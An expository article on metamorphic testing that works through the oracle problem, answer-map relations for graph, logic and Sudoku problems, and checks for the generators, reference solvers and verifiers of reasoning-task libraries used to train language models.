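# Metamorphic Testing and Consistency Checks Across Equivalent Reasoning Task Instances

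## Testing programs when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing tests software by comparing a program's outputs on two or more related inputs. The tester does not need to know the correct output for any of them, only how the correct outputs must relate to each other. For example, a program that computes the straight-line distance between two towns should return the same number when the tester enters the towns in reverse order. The method began in 1998 with ordinary programs for searching lists, finding routes and solving equations. Researchers now also apply it to language models, and to the programs that write and grade the reasoning problems developers use to train and test those models.

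### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it on some input and deciding whether the output is right. Software engineers call the procedure that makes this decision a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle can be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who knows what to expect. The oracle problem is that there is often no oracle, or only one that is impractical to use.

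The standard example, given by Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, is a program that computes the sine function. Suppose it returns −0.5365 for sin(12), with the angle in radians. A pocket calculator will confirm this value, but the calculator runs its own sine program, which someone also had to test. Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, make the example harder by asking for 99 decimal places.

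Finding shortest paths raises the same difficulty. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them, and here every edge has a length. The program receives a graph and two nodes and returns the shortest path from one to the other. A tester can easily confirm that the edges on that path exist and that their lengths add up. Confirming that no shorter path exists is another matter. In a graph of 20 nodes with an edge between every pair, roughly 17 quadrillion different paths lead from one given node to another without visiting any node twice. There are faster checks than listing them all, but they need more than the program's one path. (With the distance from the start to every node in hand, for instance, a tester could go through the edges one by one and look for any that would shorten a route.)

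Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, came to this problem by asking how to use tests that a program had passed. Testers usually set these aside, but they proposed building new tests from them. One of their examples is a program that searches a sorted list for a number by repeatedly halving the range. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and a faulty line makes the program skip an element whenever the search moves to the right. The program still finds 25 in sixth place, so the test passes. Searching next for the neighbours 18 and 40 exposes the fault, because the program misses both.

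In that example, the tester knows the positions of 18 and 40. For shortest paths, the tester may not know any right answer, so the proposal was to run the program again with the start and destination swapped. In an undirected graph, whose edges run both ways, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. If the two runs return different distances, the program is faulty.

Segura and colleagues point to two earlier forms of this kind of check. Manuel Blum and others tested numerical programs against identities such as P(x) = P(x₁) + P(x₂), and a fault-tolerance technique reran a program on the same input expressed in a different form. Metamorphic testing extended the idea from identities to relations of any kind. According to Chen and Tse, it started as a way to generate tests but soon became better known as a way to test programs without an oracle.

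### Checking a relation instead of an answer

For the sine function, a suitable relation is sin(π − x) = sin x. The tester runs the program on 12 and on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and checks that the outputs agree except for rounding. If the first run returned −0.5366 and the second −0.4121, at least one output would be wrong, and the tester would know this without looking up the correct value.

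An instance is one concrete problem, such as the sine of 12, or one graph with one pair of endpoints. The tester makes a follow-up instance from a source instance. A metamorphic relation is a statement that if two or more inputs are related in a specified way, their correct outputs must also be related in a specified way. A violation is a pair of outputs that breaks the relation.

*Metamorphic Testing*, a review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), defines the method formally. Let f be the function that the program should compute. A metamorphic relation R is a property that must hold among two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their correct outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The tester substitutes the program P for f and checks whether R still holds. The property that sine values lie between −1 and 1 is also useful to check, but it is not a metamorphic relation because it involves only one input at a time.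 A metamorphic relation does not have to be an equality. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should not increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380.

The shortest-path program in the 1998 report shows how a violation comes about. A standard algorithm keeps, for every node v, the length D[v] of the best path to v so far. At each step it picks the nearest node k that it has not yet dealt with and asks whether going through k gives a shorter way to v:

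D[v] = min(D[v], D[k] + length of the edge from k to v)

The faulty version omits the minimum, so it overwrites D[v] with the newest value even when the old one was smaller. Two small triangles are enough to show the effect.

| Edge a–b | Edge a–c | Edge c–b | Output, a to b | Output, b to a | Correct distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

In the first triangle, the program starts at a with D[c] = 1 and D[b] = 3. It picks c, the nearer node, and replaces the correct 3 with 1 + 5 = 6. Starting at b, it has D[a] = 3 and D[c] = 5, picks a at once, and stops with the right answer. The outputs 6 and 3 violate the relation. In this case the tester can tell which run went wrong, because a path of length 3 exists and the shortest distance therefore can't be 6. Usually a violation shows only that at least one output is wrong.

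In the second triangle, the same program is wrong by the same amount in both directions, so the relation still holds. Satisfying a metamorphic relation is therefore necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A violation proves that the program has a fault, but a sine program that returned 0 for every input would always satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour and sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, so a metamorphic check is complete but not sound.

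Another relation can catch what the first one missed. If the program's path from a to b runs through c, then the distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the distance from a to b. On the second triangle, the faulty program returns 4 and 10 for the two parts, which add up to 14 instead of 9. But adding relations does not in general turn them into an oracle. Chen and colleagues note in the 2018 review that even a complete set of relations, if anyone could write it down, might not be equivalent to an oracle.

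A metamorphic test is valid only if its relation holds for the problem. On a directed graph, where some edges run one way only, the distance from a to b can differ from the distance from b to a, so a test that swaps the endpoints can report violations in a correct program.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, gave students three hours of training and then asked them to find relations for five Java programs. A tool produced 4,733 faulty copies of these programs, each with one small mechanical change. For comparison, the researchers ran random tests on the copies and checked the outputs against the correct program, which served as a true oracle. On four of the five programs, the students' relations together caught at least as many faulty copies as the oracle did, and on the fifth they caught slightly fewer. The relations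 could beat the oracle because the two methods ran different test inputs. The result is encouraging, but it covers only short programs, none longer than 929 lines.

Even when an oracle exists, checking relations can reveal faults that checking a single output misses. Another program in the 1998 report solves systems of linear equations, where a solution can be tested by substituting it back into the equations. On one system of three equations, the program's answer passes that test. Swapping the second and third equations cannot change the solution, but the program no longer finds it after the swap.

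### Reasoning problems from a generator

Many of the reasoning problems in current language-model training come from programs. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 such tasks, from algebra and logic to graph problems and games. Each task has a generator, a program that takes a random seed and difficulty settings and produces an instance, usually with a reference answer, the answer stored as correct. A language model replies to the instance, and another program, the verifier, scores the reply. For some tasks, the verifier can compare the reply with the reference answer. For others, such as finding a shortest path in a graph, several answers may be correct but the generator stores only one, so the verifier has to examine the reply itself.

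In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model is the policy, which maps a situation to an action, or here an instance to an answer. The verifier's score is the reward. The model attempts an instance, the verifier scores the attempt without human grading, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In their experiments, Stojanovski and colleagues gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for proper formatting.

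*RLVE* (2025), a paper on a later suite of 400 such environments, treats tasks such as sorting lists as tools for teaching the reasoning behind them. The aim is not the sorted list itself, which an ordinary program produces faster and without mistakes. There is some evidence that this works. In tests by Stojanovski and colleagues, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, an established set of mathematics problems, after training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry. On the school-level word problems of GSM8K, it gained half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error.

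The oracle problem remains even when every instance comes with a reference answer, because programs produce both the reference answers and the verifier's verdicts, and the generator is built to produce more instances than anyone could read. Metamorphic testing can therefore target three parts of this pipeline: the generator, the program that computes the reference answers, and the verifier.

To test the generator and its reference solver, the program that works out the answers, the tester rewrites an instance, runs the solver on both versions and compares the two answers. A fault here would make training penalise correct replies. To test the verifier, the tester rewrites an instance and a submitted answer together, for instance by renaming the nodes in both a graph and a path through it. The result, pass or fail, must stay the same. To test the policy, the tester gives the model both versions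 of the problem and compares its answers.

The verifier can already check the policy's answers, but the relation also tests whether success on a problem depends on how it is written, which a score doesn't measure. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 graph problems, and 80 of the same 100 after the nodes are renamed. The first model fails on the same 20 problems both times, while the second fails on a different 20 after the renaming. The second model's success depends on the names, but only a problem-by-problem comparison reveals this because the two models' scores are identical.

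Unlike the sine program, a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), points out that this can happen even when the model's settings always select the most probable next word. A single violation is thus weaker evidence against a model than against a solver that always gives the same output for the same input. The survey also calls the oracle problem particularly severe for language models, because many of their tasks have no single right answer. That reason applies less to generated puzzles, whose answers a program can check.

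Rewritten instances are still useful when a generator can always supply new ones. Stojanovski and colleagues write that no two of their generated instances are identical, which they say removes the worry that a model has memorised the answers. But some tasks, such as spelling three-letter words backwards, have a limited number of possible instances, so they must eventually repeat. Two instances can also differ in all their names and still pose the same problem. The researchers' library has settings that change variable names, number formats and framing but not the difficulty.

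A metamorphic test needs only one program and at least two different instances. The follow-up instance is close enough to its source that the output for one can serve as a check on the output for the other. Fresh random instances each need their own reference answer, and they yield an average over unrelated problems. Another kind of check compares two independently written programs on the same instance. This requires a second program, and Liu and colleagues note that separately written versions can share the same fault.

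## Transformations and what they do to the answer

For most rewritten reasoning problems, the metamorphic relation takes the form of a single equation. Let x be the source instance, a(x) its correct answer, and g the transformation that turns it into the follow-up instance. The transformation is valid if, for every instance the tester applies it to,

a(g(x)) = φ(a(x))

The answer map φ turns the correct answer of the source instance into the correct answer of the follow-up instance. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) uses this formulation for questions about charts. Tripling every value in a chart triples the correct reading of any bar, so φ(a) = 3a. Redrawing the chart in another style leaves the correct reading unchanged, so φ(a) = a. This special case is called invariance. The general case, in which the answer changes exactly as φ specifies, is called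 equivariance.

The tester compares the output for g(x) with φ applied to the output for x. This requires a sound argument that φ maps the correct answer for x to the correct answer for g(x), and no such argument exists for some rewrites that look harmless.

### One graph, several rewrites

One example task is to find the shortest path from A to D in a graph with four nodes and five edges: A–B of length 4, A–C of length 1, C–B of length 2, B–D of length 5 and C–D of length 8. Four paths from A to D visit no node twice.

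| Path | Source | All edges × 3 | All edges + 10 | Edges at D + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C–B–D | 8 | 24 | 38 | 18 |
| A–B–D | 9 | 27 | 29 | 19 |
| A–C–D | 9 | 27 | 29 | 19 |
| A–B–C–D | 14 | 42 | 44 | 24 |

Relabelling is the simplest transformation, and it does not appear in the table because it changes no lengths. Suppose A becomes B, B becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes A, all at once. The task is now to find the shortest path from B to A, which is B–D–C–A, still of length 8. φ renames the nodes if the required answer is the path and does nothing if it is only the length, so relabelling is an equivariance for the first question and an invariance for the second. The tester must also rename the endpoints in the question. In the relabelled graph, the shortest path from A to D has length 7, so a tester who changed only the edges would report a violation in a correct solver.

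*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska et al., 2025) gives both versions in matrix form. Let M be the graph's adjacency matrix, which records in row i and column j whether an edge joins nodes i and j, and let P be a matrix that reorders the nodes. A function that returns one answer for the whole graph should satisfy f(PMPᵀ) = f(M), and one that returns a value for each node should satisfy f(PMPᵀ) = Pf(M). Graph neural networks have these properties by construction, but language models don't, because they receive the graph as text and relabelling the nodes changes the text.

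Tripling the weights multiplies the length of every path by 3. The ranking stays the same, so the path is still A–C–B–D and its length is 24. Any positive factor works the same way.

Adding 10 to every edge is not valid because it can change which path is shortest. The path A–C–B–D has three edges and grows by 30, while A–B–D and A–C–D have two each and grow by 20. Those two now tie for shortest at 29, while the original shortest path has length 38. The mistake is easy to miss because a small constant doesn't change the answer here, so a tester who tried 0.5 would see no problem. With c added to every edge, the original shortest path has length 8 + 3c and the other two have 9 + 2c, so it stays the shortest as long as c is below 1. The University of Washington course reading *negative edges* says students often suggest the same trick to remove negative edge lengths, and rejects it because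 it adds more to paths with more edges.

There is a correct way to add to the edges. Eppstein (2024), in *Changing weights without changing the shortest paths*, gives every node v a height h(v) and replaces the length of an edge from u to v with

length − h(u) + h(v)

Along a path, the height of each intermediate node enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the endpoints count. Every path from A to D changes by h(D) − h(A). The last column of the table is the case in which D has height 10 and the other nodes 0. Each path enters D exactly once and pays 10, and the answer map adds 10 to the length. (Edges leading out of D would become 10 shorter, but no path in the table uses one.)

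Some edits have a predictable effect on the answer but no answer map. After the tester deletes the edge C–B, the shortest length is 9, which can't be computed from the old answer alone. The tester can only check an inequality, which is a weaker relation: removing an edge can't make the shortest path shorter. Khanbayov and Kurban include a similar edit, deleting the tallest bar of a chart, which changes the answer to "which is largest" to the runner-up. They can look up the runner-up in the data, which amounts to answering the follow-up question directly. This is easy for a bar chart, but doing the same for a hard graph problem would bring back the oracle problem.

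### A catalogue of transformations

| Problem | Transformation | Effect on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean formula | Permute clauses, or literals within a clause | None |
| Boolean formula | Permute variables | Satisfiability stays; values in an assignment move with the names |
| Boolean formula | Flip all literals of one variable | Satisfiability stays; that variable's value flips |
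| First-order logic | Rename predicates, reorder premises, apply contraposition | None |
| First-order logic | Negate the conclusion | True and False swap; Unknown stays |
| Shortest path | Relabel nodes | Length stays; the path takes the new names |
| Shortest path | Multiply weights by c > 0 | Length times c; path stays |
| Sudoku | Relabel digits; permute rows within a band | The same change to the completed grid |
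| Maze on a square board | Rotate or reflect | Positions and directions turn with the board |

The Boolean formulas in the table are in conjunctive normal form: a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause joins literals with "or" and a literal is a variable or its negation. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, use an example small enough to follow by hand:

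(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

The formula is true only when both variables are false. Reversing the order of the clauses does not change the solution. Flipping x₁ means replacing every x₁ with ¬x₁ and every ¬x₁ with x₁. The only solution then has x₁ true and x₂ false. If we then also swap the two variables, the only solution has x₁ false and x₂ true.

Papers are sometimes imprecise about which answer an invariance refers to. *NSNet* (2022), which describes a neural network for such formulas, counts permuting the variables as an invariance and states that the satisfying assignments are unaffected. Its own example, (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), contradicts this. The formula is true when x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false, but that assignment fails if x₁ and x₂ are swapped throughout the formula, because the first clause becomes x₂ ∨ ¬x₁. The new formula is still satisfiable and has the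 same number of solutions, but the values of x₁ and x₂ must also be swapped to turn each original solution into a solution of the new formula.

Formulas with arithmetic allow a few more rewrites. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decide whether formulas about integers, arrays and similar objects can be true. A yearly competition compares these solvers, and its scrambler rewrites every benchmark first so that they can't look up stored answers. According to Weber's *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks*, the scrambler strips comments, renames all symbols, shuffles declarations and assertions, reorders the arguments of operators such as + and "and", and turns some comparisons around, so that a < b becomes b > a. In the paper's example, f(x, x) > 2·x becomes x2·2 < x1(x2, x2), where x1 and x2 are the new names of f and x. The changes must preserve satisfiability. Some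 restricted logics don't permit the rearranged terms, so the scrambler doesn't change the operators in those logics.

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests six language models using 20 relations for first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to these connectives. Each problem consists of premises and a conclusion. The answer is True if the conclusion holds in every situation where all the premises hold, False if its negation does, and Unknown otherwise. Ten of the relations rewrite a formula into an equivalent one, two rename constants or predicates, five reorder, duplicate, merge or split premises or add an irrelevant one, and three rephrase the conclusion, for instance as a double negation.

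Contraposition is a typical equivalence. "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which rules out the same situations. The converse, "Anything that can fly is a bird", is not equivalent, and a poorly designed rewriting program could easily produce it.

All 20 relations are invariances, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. They don't include negating the conclusion, which swaps True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged. This follows from the definitions. If the premises entail the negated conclusion, the old answer was False and the new one is True. If they entail the original conclusion, they also entail its double negation, so the old answer was True and the new one is False. If they entail neither, both answers are Unknown. This assumes that the premises are consistent, since contradictory premises entail everything and would make the answer both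 True and False. Zhou and colleagues ran a solver over one of their three benchmarks to remove problems with contradictory premises.

Optimisation problems often allow structural changes as well. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) tests neural networks that stand in for conventional solvers. One of its problems is to find the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Adding a node without edges raises the best size by exactly 1, because every largest set must include the new node. Deleting that node from the new answer gives an answer to the original problem. In the shortest-path example, the tester could split the edge B–D with a new node E, giving B–E length 2 and E–D length 3. The answer becomes A–C–B–E–D, of length 8.

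In Sudoku, the digits are only nine symbols, so any of the 362,880 ways of renaming them is valid. The tester may also swap two rows that run through the same three boxes, exchange whole bands of three rows, do the same with columns, or reflect the grid along a diagonal. Swapping rows 1 and 4 is not valid in general, because it moves digits into other boxes, where they may repeat digits already there. Square boards have eight rotations and reflections, counting the one that leaves everything in place. If the solution to a maze begins "up, right", a quarter turn clockwise makes it "right, down". The rules of the game have to allow the turn. Chess pawns only move forward, so a quarter turn changes the meaning of a chess position.

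A transformation can change how much work a question takes even when the answer stays the same. Herbst and colleagues point out that relabelling the nodes leaves the work the same, at least when the labels contain no hints, but that reordering the edges may not. If the edges were grouped by node, shuffling them means a reader has to search the whole text for each node's neighbours instead of finding them in one place. Khanbayov and Kurban designed their chart edits to keep the difficulty the same, but they found that deleting the tallest bar made questions easier by 6.9 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and adding a constant to the values made them easier by 3.8 to 8.4 points. The answer maps are still correct in such cases, but a gap in accuracy between source and follow-up could reflect the change in difficulty.

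### How valid-looking transformations fail

Renaming is the most common transformation, and a program can get it wrong in several ways. One is to run the relabelling above as four search-and-replace commands in a row. The first turns every A into B, the second turns every B, old and new, into C, and after the fourth all the nodes are called A. To avoid this, the program has to replace all the names at once or first change them to temporary names that occur nowhere else.

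Renaming variables in formulas can cause a subtler error, variable capture. The formula ∃y (y > x) states that some number is greater than x. Renaming x to y turns it into ∃y (y > y), which is false, because the quantifier now binds a variable that was meant to stay free. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by requiring in their relations that a new name does not occur in the formulas concerned, and that a quantifier extends over a neighbouring formula only if its variable is not free there.

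The SMT competition's scrambler had bugs of both kinds. Shortly before the 2011 competition, Wintersteiger (2011) reported in *smt-comp scrambler*, a mailing-list message, the result of running it on a benchmark about symbol names. The output declared every variable under a new name, but some assertions still used two of the old names, v1 and |v0|, and so referred to variables that no longer existed. Griggio (2011), who had written the scrambler, replied the next day that the benchmark's deliberately odd names had confused its parser, and that to the best of his knowledge no other benchmark in the library triggered the bug.

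The later fault lasted longer and apparently went unnoticed in previous years. In June 2015, Weber told participants that the scrambler could produce invalid output when a benchmark shadowed a variable, that is, reused its name for another variable in a narrower scope (Weber, 2015, *SMT-COMP 2015*). In ∀x (x > 0 → ∃x (x < 0)), for example, the x in x < 0 is a different variable from the x in x > 0. The corrected scrambler gave different output in ten divisions, and the organisers reran those divisions by Weber's next message on 2 July. Specialists used this mature tool every year, so a new rewriting script for a puzzle generator deserves at least as much suspicion.

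Ties cause a different problem, because the validity condition as written assumes a single correct answer. If the edge C–D in the example is shortened from 8 to 7, A–C–D ties with A–C–B–D at length 8. A solver can correctly return either path, and it may choose differently after a relabelling. Nair and colleagues therefore state the condition for sets of answers, requiring every best answer to the follow-up to map back to a best answer to the source. Two different outputs then count as evidence of an error only if they can't both be best.

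Many tasks avoid ties by adding a convention, such as "if several paths are shortest, give the alphabetically first". This makes the answer unique, but relabelling can then change which path is correct. In the tied graph, the convention selects A–C–B–D over A–C–D. Swapping the names B and D turns the task into finding a path from A to B. The two candidates become A–C–D–B and A–C–B, and the convention selects A–C–B, the renamed version of the path it rejected before. A tester who only renames the old answer will mark a correct reply as a violation. "Smallest answer first" rules cause the same problem in puzzles where the answer is a number or a list. To avoid it, the tester can ask only for the length, accept every shortest path, or use only instances with a single best answer.

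Better programming of the solver does not remove the difficulty. Nair and colleagues note that a program that always gives the same output for the same input can't be equivariant if the instance is too symmetric. For example, a graph with edges A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D, all of length 1, stays the same when the names B and C are swapped. Once the edge list is sorted, the two versions are identical inputs, so a program that returns the path A–B–D for one must also return it for the other, where equivariance would require A–C–D.

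Rounding can create ties. Dividing the weights of the original example by 3 and rounding them to whole numbers gives edges of 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all three of the best paths now have length 3. Nair and colleagues met a related problem in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Adding a city halfway along a leg of the best tour should not change the tour's length, but their solver rounds every distance. Two cities at (0, 0) and (2, 2) are about 2.83 apart, which rounds to 3. With a new city at (1, 1), each half is about 1.41 and rounds to 1, so the leg's length falls from 3 to 2. They therefore solved both instances with a conventional solver, rather than relying on the geometry, and checked that removing the new city from the best tour gave a best tour of the original.

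Finally, renaming is valid only if the names are surface features, which are properties of how an instance is written that don't affect its correct answer. Griggio's second reason for dropping the benchmark with the odd names was that it was meant to test whether parsers could handle them, so renaming made it pointless. Some Sudoku variants require groups of cells to add up to given totals, so their digits are used as numbers and can't be interchanged. In logic problems, ordinary words often bring in unstated premises. Most readers would conclude from "Tom is a bachelor" that Tom is unmarried, but after renaming, nobody can conclude from "Tom has property P" that Tom has property Q. The answer in the formal version is Unknown both times, but renaming changes the answer for someone reading the English text.

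### Chaining transformations

Valid transformations can follow one another. If g₁ has answer map φ₁ and g₂ has answer map φ₂, then

a(g₂(g₁(x))) = φ₂(a(g₁(x))) = φ₂(φ₁(a(x)))

so the answer maps apply in the same order as the transformations. The order can matter. Adding 10 to the edges at D and then tripling all weights gives a shortest length of 3 × (8 + 10) = 54, whereas tripling first gives 24 + 10 = 34. Each transformation must also be valid for the instance that the previous one produced, and not just for the source.

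A few basic steps can generate an enormous number of follow-up instances. The Sudoku symmetries combine into 1,218,998,108,160 different transformations. This set is a group in the mathematical sense, because it contains a transformation that undoes each one. Nair and colleagues show that the relabellings and similar notation changes in their power-grid problems also form a group, as long as the arithmetic is exact.

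Rewrites of mathematical statements often can't be reversed. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, study statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of their examples replaces the assumption x > 1 with the weaker assumption x > 0. A theorem that holds for every x above 0 also holds for every x above 1, but a theorem that needs x > 1 may be false for x = 0.5. A proof of the rewritten theorem therefore gives a proof of the original, but a failure to prove the rewritten theorem doesn't show whether the original can be proved. Olejniczak and colleagues count two statements as equivalent only if permitted rewrites lead from each to the other.

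### Editing the problem or editing its text

Language models receive problems as text, so a tester can either change the underlying object and write it out again, or edit the words directly. Direct editing works for any text, including text that nobody has formalised. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations of this kind from 44 papers. Most require the answer to stay the same after a change such as replacing a word with a synonym, inserting a word or swapping characters. Others require only that the answer change, for instance when a word is replaced with its antonym. If there are three possible labels, either of the other two would satisfy such a relation, so it checks less than an answer map would.

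The main weakness of direct editing is semantic drift, a change of meaning that the tester did not intend. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with the premise "My car has four wheels" and the conclusion "I own a car". If the tester replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because a vehicle with four wheels need not be a car. A model that changes its answer from True to Unknown has reasoned correctly, but the test reports a violation. Such drift is common. When Cho and colleagues inspected 937 reported violations by hand, only about 60% were genuine. They attributed most of the false alarms to the limits of these metamorphic relations for natural language, and having a language model do the rewriting did not eliminate them.

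Zhou and colleagues instead edit the logical formula, where equivalence can be proved, and then have a language model translate the result into English, so only the translation can drift. They sampled 360 of the violations they had found, had another model flag 54 suspicious cases, and checked those by hand. Four showed real drift, and one more violation came from misreading a model's output, so five of the 360 (1.4%) were false reports. This figure is not quite comparable with the 40% from Cho and colleagues, who worked on other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and inspected their whole sample by hand. Zhou and colleagues checked only the flagged cases by hand, so their count omits any drift the model missed. The screening also compared each new text with its new formula, so it would not have revealed a benchmark problem whose original text and formula already disagreed.

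The wording of a rule can change the correct answer unnoticed. One of the 20 relations turns a conclusion q into "q or False", and Zhou and colleagues express the False part in English as "five times five equals one". If the premises entail q, the longer conclusion is True regardless of the arithmetic. If they entail the opposite of q, the longer conclusion is False only if the reader also uses the fact that five times five is not one. A model that uses only the premises could defensibly answer Unknown.

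A puzzle generator has an advantage over either approach because it already has the formal object and writes it out with a fixed template. Khanbayov and Kurban do the equivalent for charts by changing the data and redrawing the figure in exactly the same style, so nothing else varies. The template can still be ambiguous. If a program prints both A ∧ (B ∨ C) and (A ∧ B) ∨ C as "A and B or C", two problems with different answers get the same text, even if the formulas are correct.

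## Checking generators, reference solvers and verifiers

Developers of reasoning tasks can run metamorphic checks on their programs before giving any instances to a model. The solver, verifier and generator each need a separate check because their faults have different effects. A faulty solver produces wrong reference answers, a faulty verifier misgrades replies, and a faulty generator can produce instances that reveal the answer, even when every reference answer is correct.

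### The reference solver

With g for the transformation and φ for its answer map, the solver check takes three lines:

```
b1 = solve(x)
b2 = solve(g(x))
report a violation unless b2 = φ(b1)
```

If several answers can be correct, the last line should compare something that ties can't affect, such as the length of a path.

As a constructed example, take a solver that computes the distance from A to D in the four-node graph of the previous section, where the shortest path is A–C–B–D, of length 8. The program numbers the nodes from 0 to 3. For every node it correctly records the previous node on the best path from A, and for A itself it records Python's value None, because nothing comes before A. Then it walks back from D and adds up the edges:

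```
while prev[v]:
    total = total + length(prev[v], v)
    v = prev[v]
```

The loop should stop only at None. But Python treats 0 as false, just like None, so the loop also stops when the previous node is node 0. The output therefore depends on which node is numbered 0.

| Node numbered 0 | Path the loop covers | Length returned |
|---|---|---|
| D | A–C–B–D | 8 |
| A | C–B–D | 7 |
| C | B–D | 5 |
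| B | D alone | 0 |

Relabelling can't change the length of the shortest path, so any two rows of the table form a violation. Tripling the weights would miss the fault, because a solver that returns 7 for the source returns 21 for the follow-up, as φ requires.

In a larger graph, one relabelling will often miss the fault too. With 50 nodes and a shortest path through five of them, the fault shows only if the number 0 is assigned to one of the four nodes before the destination, which happens 8% of the time. If the original labelling gives the right answer, 20 random relabellings have about an 81% chance of exposing the fault. A tester who suspects this kind of slip can do better by giving the number 0 to each node in turn.

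Running the solver again on the same instance would reveal nothing, and neither would passing its answers to a verifier that relies on them. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with coding agents, describes a real case. A reference program applied a delay that contradicted the specification's own worked example. The same program had produced the reference answers, so the two agreed perfectly. The error came to light only when three language models produced identical logs, all one step earlier than the reference. (Relabelling would probably not have helped here, since the delay is the same whatever the names are.)

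*Reasoning Core* (2026) reports a similar loop in its audit of the 105 generators in Reasoning Gym, the library by Stojanovski and colleagues. The algebra package SymPy may fail to solve an integral and return it unevaluated, and the integration task's generator stores this as the reference answer. The verifier differentiates an answer and compares the result with the original function. Differentiating an unsolved integral gives the function back, so the verifier accepts it. Rewriting the function in an equivalent form could expose the problem if SymPy solves one version and not the other.

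### The verifier

The verifier check needs a set of test answers, some right and some wrong:

```
for each test answer y:
    s1 = score(x, y)
    s2 = score(g(x), φ(y))
    report a violation unless s1 = s2
```

φ must be defined for wrong answers as well. For relabelling this is no problem, because the tester can rename the nodes in any path, correct or not. Good wrong answers are close to right ones, such as the second-shortest path or a number that is off by one.

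In the tied graph from the previous section, A–C–B–D and A–C–D both have length 8. Any shortest path is a correct answer, but the verifier accepts only the one the solver stored, A–C–B–D. The tester swaps the names B and D as before and reruns the solver, which now stores A–C–B.

| Submitted path y | Score | Renamed path φ(y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C–B–D, length 8 | 1 | A–C–D–B | 0 |
| A–C–D, length 8 | 0 | A–C–B | 1 |
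| A–B–D, length 9 | 0 | A–D–B | 0 |

The first two rows are violations, and they appear only because the solver computed the second reference answer from scratch. If the tester had renamed the old reference answer instead, the stored path would have been A–C–D–B, all three scores would have matched, and the test would have missed the fault. The developer can fix the verifier by having it check that the submitted path exists and has the shortest length.

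*Reasoning Core* lists Reasoning Gym tasks with this fault. They have several valid answers, but replies are scored against a single sampled one. The paper separates these tasks from those with major defects because a more general verifier could accept the other answers. Until someone writes that verifier, a policy in training gets no credit for a correct reply that differs from the sampled one.

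Testing a verifier only on correct answers can't show whether it also accepts wrong ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests mathematics verifiers on answers made by transforming reference answers in ways that determine whether each result is correct. One verifier rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. The cause was a relative tolerance, which, judging by these figures, must be about one part in ten thousand.

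Suppose the question is 2,000 + 3,000 and the verifier rejects the wrong answer 5,001. If we add 10,000 to both the first number and the wrong answer, the answer becomes 15,001, which the verifier accepts. The mismatch between the two verdicts is a violation. The choice of relation matters as much here as it did for the solver. Multiplying everything by 10 would not reveal this violation, because 50,010 differs from 50,000 by the same proportion as 5,001 differs from 5,000.

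Equal scores can also hide a verifier that accepts everything. One defect in the *Reasoning Core* audit involves a true-or-false task about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The scorer converts both the reply and the reference answer to truth values, but Python counts any non-empty text as true, including the word "False". Every non-empty reply therefore gets full credit, before and after any transformation. Comparing the scores of two different answers to the same instance catches this, because "True" and "False" can't both be right.

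The transformation can also change only the notation of the answer and leave the instance alone. RawthiL's *Codeio misleading prompts*, an issue on Reasoning Gym's GitHub page, describes a task that asks for the output of a short program "in the form of a JSON object", in which every value has a name. A model replied with an object containing the values 0, 11 and 91, and the scorer scored the reply 0. The same three values as a plain list scored 1.0. The names in the model's object may have been wrong, so the reply was not clearly correct, but the list that got full marks was not an object. The comparison shows that the prompt and the scorer conflict, but not which of them the developers should change.

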